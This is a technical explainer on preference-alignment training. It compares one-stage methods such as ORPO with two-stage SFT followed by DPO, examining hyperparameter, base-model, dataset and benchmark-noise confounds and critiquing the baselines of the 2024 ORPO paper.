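# Hyperparameter, base-model and dataset confounds in comparisons of one-stage and two-stage alignment

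## One-stage and two-stage training, and what a fair comparison must hold equal

In preference alignment, a late part of language model training, developers adjust a model that already writes fluent text so that its answers come closer to the ones that people prefer, or that a judge model rates higher on their behalf. The usual method has two stages, training first on good example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. In 2024 researchers proposed methods that combine both in one stage, and reported scores as high as those of two-stage training or higher. In some later re-runs, two-stage training scored higher. But the runs in these comparisons often also differ in learning rate, starting model and data, and any of these could produce a gap in scores that looks like a difference between methods.

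### The two routes, step by step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not been trained to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and each training step raises the probability of those answers. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. Most of the comparisons discussed here use pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4.

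SFT has no term that penalizes bad answers. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), which introduced the one-stage method of that name, fine-tuned a small model on chosen answers only and found that the probability of rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen ones. The model was learning the general style of the data, which good and bad answers share. Preference training adds the missing penalty on rejected answers.

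The standard two-stage recipe is SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each SFT step takes a batch of prompts with good answers, computes the probability the model gives each answer, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise it. After one or more epochs (passes through the data), the developer makes two copies of the model, continues training one, and freezes the other as the reference model. Each DPO step takes a batch of preference pairs and, for each pair, computes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the model in training and the reference model. From these four numbers it calculates how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one since SFT ended, and the update increases that distance. On the first step the two copies are identical, so the distance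 is zero for every pair.

ORPO starts from the base model and needs no second copy of it. Each training step draws a batch of preference pairs and uses the one model to compute the probability of both answers in each pair. It then adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer to a penalty that shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and updates the model once using the sum. Hong and colleagues count two forward passes (runs of a text through the network) per pair, compared with four for DPO.

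### The losses

Write p(c) and p(r) for the probabilities that the model in training gives to the whole chosen and the whole rejected answer, and q(c) and q(r) for those of the reference model. Logarithms are natural. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For one preference pair,

DPO loss = −log σ( β × M ), with M = log( p(c) / q(c) ) − log( p(r) / q(r) ).

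M is the log-ratio margin, the distance described above, and β is a positive constant set by the developer. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Lambert derives the loss by treating β × log( p / q ) as the model's implicit reward for an answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, σ(β × M) is then the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. Lambert points out that because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

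ORPO and ASFT work with a probability averaged over the length of the answer. Call it m: the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The odds of an answer are m / (1 − m), the likelihood of producing it relative to not producing it. Then

ORPO loss = −log m(c) + λ × ( −log σ( log odds(c) − log odds(r) ) ).

The first term is the SFT loss. The second is the odds-ratio penalty, and λ is its weight. ASFT, or aligned supervised fine-tuning, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, proposed some months later, keeps the same frame but scores the two answers separately:

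ASFT loss = −log m(c) + λ × ( −log σ( log odds(c) ) − log σ( −log odds(r) ) ).

Since the sigmoid of an answer's log-odds is just its probability, the bracket reduces to −log m(c) − log( 1 − m(r) ). The chosen answer's probability should go up and the rejected answer's should go down, each regardless of the other. (This makes ASFT's loss an upper bound on ORPO's.)

SimPO, another method of 2024, complicates the vocabulary. Its loss is

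SimPO loss = −log σ( β × ( log m(c) − log m(r) ) − γ ),

where γ is a target margin that the chosen answer should exceed. There is no reference model in it, and no SFT term either. Researchers normally run it on a model that has already had SFT, so it is a two-stage method. Wang and colleagues nonetheless group it with ORPO as a single-step approach, and a reader who equates "no reference model" with "one stage" will put it on the wrong side of the comparison.

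### What β and λ do

The two constants are easy to confuse. β scales the preference score inside the sigmoid, while λ sits outside it and weights the whole preference term against the SFT term. DPO and SimPO have a β but no λ. ORPO and ASFT as first published have a λ but no β, which amounts to fixing β at 1. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) adds a β to both methods to compare them with the others. It warns in a footnote that some code uses the name "beta" for λ, so "beta = 0.1" in a configuration file can mean either constant. Wang and colleagues also write λ as β in their paper, and they write DPO's β as α.

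To see how β affects DPO, suppose the margin M for some pair has reached 2. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as large under the model in training as under the reference model. The gradient of the loss is β times a weight w times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, where w = 1 − σ(β × M). The weight is 0.5 at the start of training and falls towards zero as the margin widens.

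| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled margin β × M, at M = 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| DPO probability that the chosen answer wins | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| Gradient weight w | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| β × w | 0.0450 | 0.00495 |
| Margin at which w falls to 0.25 | 11 | 110 |
| Margin at which w falls to 0.05 | 29 | 294 |
| Margin at which w falls to 0.01 | 46 | 460 |

At a margin of 2 the two settings hardly differ in w, but they differ in how far the model can move before the loss flattens. Suppose that a pair has almost no effect on training once w falls to 0.05, that both answers are 300 tokens long, and that the chosen answer gains as much log-probability as the rejected one loses. At β = 0.1 the model reaches that point by changing the probability of each token by about 5% on average. At β = 0.01 the average token's probability has to change by a factor of about 1.6, which would make it a very different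 model. In this sense, as Lambert puts it, a large β keeps the model close to the reference and a small one lets it move away, perhaps too far.

β values can't be compared directly across methods. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer while SimPO averages them, so for 300-token answers SimPO's margin is about 300 times smaller for the same change in the model. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore searched β between 0.001 and 0.1 for DPO and between 0.05 and 5 for SimPO on their Llama models.

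With a small λ, ORPO is very close to plain SFT. For a pair with m(c) = 0.5 and m(r) = 0.4, ORPO's gradient pushes the rejected answer's average log-probability down about 6% as strongly as it pushes the chosen answer's up when λ = 0.1, and about 37% as strongly when λ = 1. Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Mistral 7B. The probabilities of chosen and rejected answers stayed close together at λ = 0.1, separated at 0.5, and both fell at 1.0 while the distance between them grew. The model with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one with 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning questions but better on open-ended ones such as roleplay, so there may be no single best λ even for one model.

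### Why β and the learning rate go together

The optimiser mostly keeps the run with β = 0.1 from taking larger steps than the run with β = 0.01, even though β × w in the table is nine times as large. Nearly all of this training uses Adam or a close relative, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, then multiplies by the learning rate. If every gradient becomes nine times smaller, the numerator and denominator both shrink ninefold and the step stays the same. The cancellation is imperfect because Adam adds a small constant to the denominator. Many training set-ups also cap the overall size of the gradient before Adam receives it (Gorbatovski and colleagues cap it at 2), and the cap may affect some batches at β = 0.1 and none at β = 0.01. The cancellation does not apply to λ, which multiplies only one of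 two terms and so changes the direction of the update as well as its size.

Adam does not remove the differences in w between pairs. At a larger β, pairs that the model already separates widely lose influence sooner, and the harder pairs dominate the update. Early in a run, when every w is near 0.5, two runs with different β and the same learning rate should look almost alike. They diverge once margins reach the tens, and whether that happens depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. β barely matters when the learning rate is very low, but little holds the model near its reference when the learning rate is high and β is small. A search over one setting with the other fixed can therefore miss the best combination. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained DPO on a dense grid of both settings in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, and recommend searching them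 jointly for each new model and dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted scores against the learning rate divided by β and found that each method's curve kept roughly the same shape between a 3-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model, as one would expect if changing one setting can partly substitute for changing the other.

### Five confounds

A confound is any difference between the compared runs, other than the method, that could itself cause the difference in scores. Five confounds recur in this literature.

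- The learning rate. A base model has to learn a whole format and manner of answering, whereas preference training after SFT makes finer adjustments, and the useful ranges hardly overlap. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one-stage runs from a base model, and from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for preference training after SFT. Giving both routes the same learning rate would look fair and probably handicap one of them.
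- β or λ. Hong and colleagues kept DPO's β at 0.1 in every run, but used a λ of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.25 for ORPO depending on the model. A default on one side and an adjusted value on the other is a common pattern, and it tends to favour the new method.
- The number of epochs, and the rule for picking a checkpoint (a saved state of the model). Hong and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs and ORPO for ten, and for most models kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. That rule is shakier than it sounds. When Mahadik and colleagues chose DPO settings by lowest held-out loss, the choice landed on average 62% of the way from the best to the worst setting on chat benchmarks. They were choosing between settings and not between epochs of one run, so the figure transfers only loosely.
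- The starting model. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are different models, and each comes as a base model and as an instruct model, which has already had its maker's own instruction training. A "one-stage" run from an instruct model is really one more stage on top of several.
- The training data. Two-stage runs often add a separate set of demonstrations, and UltraFeedback itself circulates in more than one version.

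### Equal data, equal compute or equal tuning

Removing all five is difficult because the two-stage route includes an extra training run with its own data, steps and settings, so "treating both routes equally" can mean at least three things.

A fair comparison can mean equal data. The SFT stage commonly uses UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. In the versions Gorbatovski and colleagues used, UltraChat has 207,865 training conversations and UltraFeedback has 61,135 pairs, so a two-stage model that uses both is trained on far more text than an ORPO model that uses UltraFeedback alone. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by using only UltraFeedback, with the chosen answers for SFT and then the full pairs for preference training. One objection is that this removes a real advantage of two-stage training, which can draw on plentiful demonstrations that have no rejected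 counterpart. Whether that advantage should count as part of the method depends on what the reader wants to know.

Holding compute equal gives a different design. By the usual rule of thumb, a forward pass takes one unit of compute and a backward pass (the computation of the gradient) takes two. If all answers are equally long, an epoch of SFT on the chosen answers takes 3 units per pair, an epoch of DPO takes 8, and an epoch of ORPO takes 6. Two epochs of ORPO (12 units) are therefore close to one epoch of SFT plus one of DPO (11 units). Gorbatovski and colleagues tried one and two epochs for their one-stage runs for a similar reason, to keep the budgets comparable. If the SFT stage uses all of UltraChat, the two-stage route takes about as much compute as three epochs of ORPO on UltraFeedback, but a third pass over the same pairs is a poor substitute for training on new text.

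The third possibility is equal tuning effort, which is hard to define because the two routes have different numbers of hyperparameters. A one-stage run has a learning rate, a λ and a number of epochs. SFT followed by DPO has two learning rates, two numbers of epochs and a β, so the same number of trial runs covers the larger space more thinly. In the UltraFeedback-only experiment, the one-stage search covered 24 combinations per method (three learning rates, four values of λ, one or two epochs), while the search for preference training after SFT covered three learning rates with a fixed SFT model. For their main comparison, the same researchers tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for nearly every method, again from one fixed SFT model. Mahadik and colleagues also held the SFT learning rate constant in their main runs and left a joint search of both stages to future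 work. Even careful studies therefore tune the first stage little, which if anything understates what the two-stage route can do. Equal grids don't guarantee a fair comparison either, since a grid can contain the best region for one method and stop short of it for another. Mahadik and colleagues advise extending the range whenever the best value lies at its edge.

### The benchmarks and their error bars

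Three benchmarks carry most of the rankings, and in all three another language model does the judging.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as general instructions across a range of scenarios. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor, also a GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons the evaluated model wins. Because judge models tend to favour long answers, papers usually also report a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which statistically corrects for length.

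Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, many of them technical, and also measures a win rate against a fixed baseline model. The version these papers use does not correct for length, so a method may score higher just because it produces longer answers.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in categories such as writing, reasoning and mathematics. A judge model grades every answer on a scale from 1 to 10. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used Kimi K2.5, and scores from different judges should not be combined in one ranking.

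Which method scores higher can depend on the benchmark. *AlphaPO* (2025) gives results for DPO and SimPO on the instruct version of Llama 3 8B. Their raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are nearly equal, at 36.8% for DPO and 36.9% for SimPO. SimPO leads on the length-controlled win rate by 42.1% to 39.2%, but DPO leads on Arena-Hard by 34.1% to 32.8%.

Papers often print an error bar next to such scores. In *AlphaPO* the one for AlpacaEval 2 is a standard deviation over instructions, about 1.4 points here, and the one for Arena-Hard is a 95% confidence interval roughly 4 points wide. Both answer the question of how much the score might have moved with a different draw of prompts. For two raw win rates with errors of 1.4 points each, chance in the prompts alone can produce a gap of nearly 4 points, if one treats the errors as independent. (Both models answer the same prompts, so a paired test would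 be somewhat sharper.)

These error bars leave out the variation between training runs. A random seed sets, among other things, the order of the training data, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. It is not well known how much this matters for preference training. One measurement comes from SFT instead. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran one SFT recipe for reasoning in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The scores span 7.7 points, while the sampling error from the choice of test items is ±3.4 points. Two close scores and one much lower one suggest an occasional bad run more than steady variation between seeds.

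The limited evidence from preference methods shows less variation between runs. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, reports two training runs each for SimPO and KTO (a preference method that does not need pairs). SimPO scored 57.2% both times, while KTO scored 47.8% and 50.3%. The two KTO runs differed by 6.5 points on questions with four events, so a stable overall score can hide larger differences on subsets of questions. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports three seeds for SimPO on Llama 3 8B, and the best of several data-selection methods stayed the best. These results don't show how often changing the seed would change the ranking of one-stage and two-stage training.

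Running enough seeds to detect a true difference between recipes takes a lot of compute. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a spread between seeds of 4.4 points, detecting a true difference of 6.3 points with 90% reliability takes about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. If the spread in preference training were only 1 point, by the same formula a difference of 3 points would take three runs per method. Mahadik and colleagues used close to 12,000 GPU-hours for training and evaluation but trained each DPO setting with a single seed, which they list as a limitation.

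## The 2024 ORPO paper: its comparisons with Zephyr, DPO and plain supervised fine-tuning

Hong and colleagues released their ORPO paper in March 2024 and presented a revised version at the EMNLP conference that November. Its models are long out of date, but the paper popularized the claim that one-stage alignment can match or beat two-stage alignment. For Mistral 7B, it compares ORPO models with the leaderboard scores of other teams' chat models, chiefly Zephyr. Zephyr was a strong competitor, but it differed from the ORPO models in many ways at once. For OPT, Phi-2 and Llama-2, which are older or smaller base models, Hong and colleagues trained most of the baselines themselves. These baselines used the same preference data as ORPO but were mostly weak, and on Llama-2 they failed outright.

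### Zephyr's recipe and the leaderboard scores

A team at Hugging Face built the chat model Zephyr from the Mistral 7B base model, using a standard two-stage recipe (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). For SFT, they filtered UltraChat down to about 200,000 conversations and trained for one epoch at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each prompt, each rated by GPT-4. They took the highest-rated answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected, then trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with β = 0.1.

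Hong and colleagues trained two ORPO models from the same base model, both with λ = 0.1. Mistral-ORPO-α used the same preference pairs as Zephyr. Mistral-ORPO-β, according to the model card, KAIST AI's *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)*, used only the 61,000 pairs of a cleaned version of UltraFeedback from the company Argilla. (The Greek letters in the model names have nothing to do with the β in the loss.)

The table gives the ORPO paper's scores, with standard errors in brackets. AlpacaEval 1.0 uses the same prompts as AlpacaEval 2 but a much weaker baseline model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so its scores are far higher.

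| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr α | SFT, then DPO | 85.76 (1.23) | 8.35 (0.87) | – |
| Zephyr β | SFT, then DPO | 90.60 (1.03) | 10.99 (0.96) | 7.33 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | ORPO | 87.92 (1.14) | 11.33 (0.97) | 7.23 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | ORPO | 91.41 (1.15) | 12.20 (0.98) | 7.32 |

On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-ORPO-α leads Zephyr β by 0.34 points, or about three of the 805 prompts. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.97² + 0.96²) ≈ 1.36 points, so the lead is about a quarter of a standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.3 points in Zephyr's favour to 3.0 points in ORPO's. The same calculation for other pairs of models gives the following.

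| Comparison | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-ORPO-α over Zephyr β, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.34 | 1.36 | 80% |
| Mistral-ORPO-β over Zephyr β, AlpacaEval 2 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 38% |
| Mistral-ORPO-β over Mistral-ORPO-α, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.87 | 1.38 | 53% |
| Zephyr β over Zephyr α, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.64 | 1.30 | 4% |
| Zephyr β over Mistral-ORPO-α, AlpacaEval 1.0 | 2.68 | 1.54 | 8% |

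A paired test would have smaller standard errors, but the 0.34-point lead would probably still not be significant. For it to be significant at the usual 5% level, the two models' results would have to correlate at about 0.98 across prompts. The 1.21-point lead would require a correlation of about 0.8, which is also high for two separately trained models.

Changing only the version of the data moved ORPO's score by 0.87 points, two and a half times its 0.34-point lead over Zephyr β. That shift is also within sampling error, so it doesn't prove that the cleaning helped. But if two ORPO runs can differ by 0.87 points, whether because of the data or by chance, a 0.34-point gap between ORPO and another model is weak evidence about the method. The two Zephyr models, which came from the same team and base model and were both trained with SFT followed by DPO, differ by even more. They are 2.64 points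 apart on AlpacaEval 2, more than twice ORPO's largest lead over Zephyr β.

Mistral-ORPO-α, which shares preference data with Zephyr β, leads it on AlpacaEval 2 but is 2.68 points behind on the older AlpacaEval 1.0. When each gap is measured against its standard error, the deficit is much larger than the lead.

The remaining benchmarks also don't show which model is better. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, Zephyr β and Mistral-ORPO-β are level. *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, a web summary of the work by Hong (2024), reports that with Gemini-Pro as the judge, the better ORPO model scored 7.60 and Zephyr β scored 7.40. For the EMNLP version, Hong and colleagues added four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Zephyr β won ARC and MMLU, and Mistral-ORPO-β won HellaSwag and Winogrande, none by more than two points.

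ORPO's clearest lead is on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. In Hong's summary, Mistral-ORPO-α scores 50.1% and Mistral-ORPO-β 52.9% under the strictest scoring, against 42.3% for Zephyr β. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the gaps of 8 and 11 points are unlikely to be due to the chance selection of prompts. However, the Zephyr score comes from someone else's social-media post, and small differences in prompt formatting can change scores like these.

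### What else differed between the Mistral models

Even a large gap between Zephyr and the ORPO models would have been hard to attribute to the one-stage loss. Zephyr was trained on about 200,000 extra conversations, many with several turns, while the ORPO models were trained only on single-turn data. Two teams chose the learning rates, schedules and batch sizes separately. Mistral-ORPO-β also had cleaner preference pairs than Zephyr, so Mistral-ORPO-α is the better comparison, although Hong and colleagues put the higher-scoring β in their abstract.

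The ORPO paper is unclear about the number of training epochs. According to a caption, the Mistral results came from a single epoch on UltraFeedback. The appendix gives ten epochs for ORPO and makes no exception for Mistral, but its description of choosing the best checkpoint lists only OPT, Phi-2 and Llama-2. The most likely reading is that the Mistral models were trained for one epoch and the others for up to ten.

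The evaluations also differed. Hong and colleagues ran their own models through AlpacaEval but copied Zephyr's scores from the official leaderboard. This may matter because scores from different set-ups are hard to compare, at least on AlpacaEval 1.0. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested Zephyr β on that version, with one fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge, and got 86.3, compared with 90.60 on the leaderboard. For the 7B version of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat model, they got 87.3, compared with 71.34 in the ORPO paper.

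All the AlpacaEval figures in the ORPO paper are raw win rates, but longer answers probably didn't inflate ORPO's scores. Hong and colleagues later reported in the project's repository that Mistral-ORPO-β had a length-controlled win rate of 14.7%, higher than its raw win rate of 12.20%.

### The settings of the authors' own runs

With the smaller and older base models, Hong and colleagues trained the competing models on the same data, which is necessary to isolate the effect of the method. For the two-stage runs, they first used SFT on the chosen answers of the preference pairs, then applied DPO to the resulting model. The table lists the March 2024 settings alongside Zephyr's.

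| Run | Peak learning rate | Epochs | β or λ | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, ORPO paper | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | – | end of training |
| DPO, ORPO paper | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | up to 3 | β = 0.1 | lowest evaluation loss, mostly epoch 1 or 2 |
| ORPO, ORPO paper | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | up to 10 | λ = 0.25 (Phi-2), 0.2 (Llama-2), 0.1 (Mistral) | lowest evaluation loss, except Mistral |
| SFT, Zephyr | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | – | end of training |
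| DPO, Zephyr | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | β = 0.1 | end of training |

The EMNLP version keeps the March version's baselines and its settings for all three methods. It corrects the size of Zephyr's SFT data from 20,000 conversations to 200,000 and adds measurements of training time.

Hong and colleagues cite Zephyr as the model for their schedule of one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, but their DPO learning rate is ten times Zephyr's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. In an earlier paper, Ivison and colleagues had applied Zephyr's DPO settings to Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and described this low rate as "required for stable and effective DPO training". The rate in the ORPO paper is also five times the highest rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues later tried for preference training after SFT. A rate this high doesn't guarantee a bad model, since batch size and model size matter too, but it is a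 risky choice when only one DPO setting is tried.

The tuning was also uneven, since ORPO's λ varied by model while DPO's β stayed fixed. The appendix nonetheless describes ORPO as needing no special hyperparameter beyond the learning rate and number of epochs, and it gives no λ for the OPT runs.

Choosing checkpoints by evaluation loss may have further disadvantaged DPO. Tunstall and colleagues' Zephyr model fitted its training pairs almost perfectly after one epoch of DPO, which normally signals overfitting, yet their best model was trained for three. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60 on AlpacaEval 1.0, against 7.00 and 86.07 for a model trained for one epoch. If they had stopped when the evaluation loss began to rise, as Hong and colleagues did, they might well have kept a weaker model.

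### Phi-2: a large gap over a weak baseline

Phi-2 is a Microsoft base model with 2.7 billion parameters. It is the largest model on which the ORPO paper gives benchmark scores for all three methods.

| Phi-2 trained with | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.37 (1.77) | 0.11 (0.06) |
| SFT, then DPO | 50.63 (1.77) | 0.78 (0.22) |
| ORPO | 71.80 (1.59) | 6.35 (0.74) |

ORPO leads DPO by 5.57 points on AlpacaEval 2, about seven standard errors, and by 21 points on the older benchmark. Sampling error can't explain this gap, and its cause is still an open question.

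On AlpacaEval 2, the two-stage Phi-2 model (SFT then DPO) had a win rate of 0.78%, equivalent to about six wins in 805, and the SFT model had a rate of 0.11%, or about one win. On AlpacaEval 1.0, DPO improved on SFT by 2.26 points, less than the 2.5-point standard error of that difference. So either DPO does little for Phi-2 or this particular run was ineffective.

Results from other teams are not enough to decide between the two. Ivison and colleagues gained 11.2 points on the same benchmark by adding DPO to their 7B model, 10.6 at 13B and 8.5 at 70B. Tunstall and colleagues gained only 0.42 points on AlpacaEval 1.0 from one epoch of DPO on Mistral, but their SFT model already scored 85.65 and had less room to improve.

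I would put more weight on the 23-point gap between ORPO and SFT on AlpacaEval 1.0. Both runs start from the same base model and are trained to imitate the same chosen answers. ORPO adds a penalty with a weight of 0.25, and it was also trained for up to ten epochs, compared with one for SFT.

The paper does not report which epoch the Phi-2 checkpoint came from, so readers can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of longer training.

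### Llama-2: baselines that did not work

Llama-2 7B trained with ORPO (λ = 0.2) scored 81.26% on AlpacaEval 1.0 and 9.44% on AlpacaEval 2. Meta's Llama-2 chat models scored 71.34% and 4.96% at 7B, and 81.09% and 7.70% at 13B. The ORPO result is good for a run on a public dataset, but Meta used different data and a different method (reinforcement learning from human feedback), so the comparison provides little evidence on whether one-stage alignment works better than two-stage.

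The relevant baselines would have been SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO on the same base model. Hong and colleagues trained both but report that the models' outputs "could not be evaluated". They take this as support for ORPO, which they say can learn the desired domain and the preferences quickly from limited data.

That inference is weak because the SFT model had already failed before DPO began, so the Llama-2 experiment didn't test DPO on a working SFT model. DPO can't be expected to make up for failed SFT. When Tunstall and colleagues skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to the Mistral base model, the model failed to learn the chat format, printed formatting markers in its answers and scored 30.76% on AlpacaEval 1.0.

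Two-stage training was already known to work on Llama-2 7B. Four months before the ORPO paper, Ivison and colleagues reported that the model scored 73.9% on AlpacaEval 1.0 after SFT and 85.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback. Their SFT stage used a much larger mixture of about 326,000 examples, so this doesn't prove that SFT on UltraFeedback alone would have done as well. The 85.1% also can't be compared directly with ORPO's 81.26%, because the judging set-ups differed. Relative to Llama-2-Chat 7B within each set-up, ORPO did better, scoring 10 points above that model while the DPO model scored 2 points below it.

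Hong and colleagues' explanation also has a problem. It relies on a factor of 1 / (1 − m) in the gradient of the odds-ratio penalty, where m is an answer's average token probability. This factor grows as the probability rises, but the March version describes it as amplifying the gradient when the probability is low, which would help a base model that has yet to learn the format. The EMNLP version corrects the description but keeps the explanation. At m = 0.1, typical of early training, the factor is only 1.11.

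It is unclear why the DPO model failed. The paper reports an average similarity of 0.57 between its answers to different prompts, close to the 0.60 for the Phi-2 DPO model, so it did produce text and wasn't repeating one string for every prompt. It may have had too little training, or there may have been an error in the chat format or in the token that ends an answer.

A failed baseline is evidence for ORPO only if such failures are more likely when ORPO is the better method, and a formatting error or a badly chosen setting is about as likely either way. The failure is mainly useful as a warning about the other baselines. The Phi-2 and OPT runs used the same SFT and DPO settings as the Llama-2 runs, and a fault that ruins one model may only lower another's scores, where nobody would notice it.

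### OPT: win rates according to a reward model

The paper's most systematic comparison uses OPT, an older family of base models from Meta, at 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues trained each size on UltraFeedback with SFT, DPO, ORPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that, like DPO, starts from the SFT model. They then repeated the training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

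For each dataset, Hong and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on the preference pairs to produce a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scores ORPO's answer above the competitor's. The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates how often DPO would beat SFT, assuming the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model.

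| Dataset and model | ORPO over SFT | ORPO over PPO | ORPO over DPO | DPO over SFT (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2 | 71.4 | 48.8 | 74 |
| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5 | 85.8 | 50.5 | 80 |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 62 |
| HH-RLHF, 125M | 84.0 | 66.1 | 41.7 | 88 |
| HH-RLHF, 350M | 82.7 | 79.4 | 49.4 | 83 |
| HH-RLHF, 1.3B | 78.0 | 65.9 | 70.9 | 59 |

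ORPO outperforms SFT at every model size on both datasets. It does worse than DPO at 125M parameters, about the same at 350M and better at 1.3B. Hong and colleagues emphasise this trend and present the Phi-2 results as its continuation.

The implied column suggests that the trend reflects DPO getting worse with model size more than ORPO getting better. ORPO's advantage over SFT does not grow with model size and is lowest at 1.3B on both datasets, while DPO's implied win rate over SFT drops from 88% to 59% on HH-RLHF and from 80% to 62% between the two larger sizes on UltraFeedback. DPO probably doesn't lose its effect in general as models grow, because Ivison and colleagues saw gains of 8.5 to 11.2 points between 7B and 70B with a tenth of the learning rate. If a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ suits a model of 125 million parameters but is too high for one ten times as large, that would produce the pattern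 in the table, though three sizes with one setting each can't confirm it.

The choice of judge also limits these results, because a reward model trained on a dataset's own labels measures how well an answer fits those labels, including any preference for length or style they reflect. The paper's standard deviations, at most about 1 point, come from three rounds of sampled answers and do not include variation between training runs.

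### What the HH-RLHF runs show about harmlessness

Hong and colleagues introduce preference alignment partly as a remedy for harmful and unethical outputs, but their only experiment on data about harm, the HH-RLHF runs, doesn't measure harmlessness separately. The dataset mixes pairs about helpfulness with pairs about harmlessness, one reward model scores both, and the paper reports a single overall win rate. A method could reach a 70.9% win rate over DPO by being more helpful but no safer. The largest model in these runs has 1.3 billion parameters.

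There is no harmlessness result for the 7B models. According to Tatsu Lab's documentation, *alpaca eval* does not measure the risks a model could cause, and Tunstall and colleagues note that they did not consider safety when they built Zephyr.

Such a comparison would have needed to control the SFT data especially carefully. Ivison and colleagues measured how often models produce toxic text on ToxiGen, a test built around statements about minority groups. The rate was 64.0% for Zephyr β and 0.5% for their own 7B DPO model. The two models had the same DPO settings and much the same preference data, but different base models and SFT data. Their model's rate had already fallen to 7.0% after SFT alone. On this measure, differences outside the preference method can have a larger effect than one would expect from replacing DPO with ORPO.

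### Cost, memory and data

The strongest argument for ORPO is its simplicity, since it needs only one training run and no reference model. In the EMNLP version of the paper, Hong and colleagues timed one epoch on UltraFeedback with Mistral 7B on two A100 GPUs. DPO took 12.6 hours and ORPO took 5.5, and each GPU could fit four pairs at a time with ORPO but only one with DPO. The number of forward and backward passes predicts a time saving of only a quarter, so much of the measured 56% saving probably comes from the freed memory. DPO can get part of this saving too, because its reference model never changes and a developer can compute that model's probabilities once, before training.

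Whether ORPO saves compute overall depends on the number of epochs. Ten epochs of ORPO at 5.5 hours each take 55 hours, which is longer than three epochs of DPO (38 hours) plus a short SFT stage on the same data. But if the Mistral models really were trained for a single epoch, ORPO on 61,000 pairs took less than a fifth of the compute of Zephyr's whole recipe, assuming all texts are equally long.

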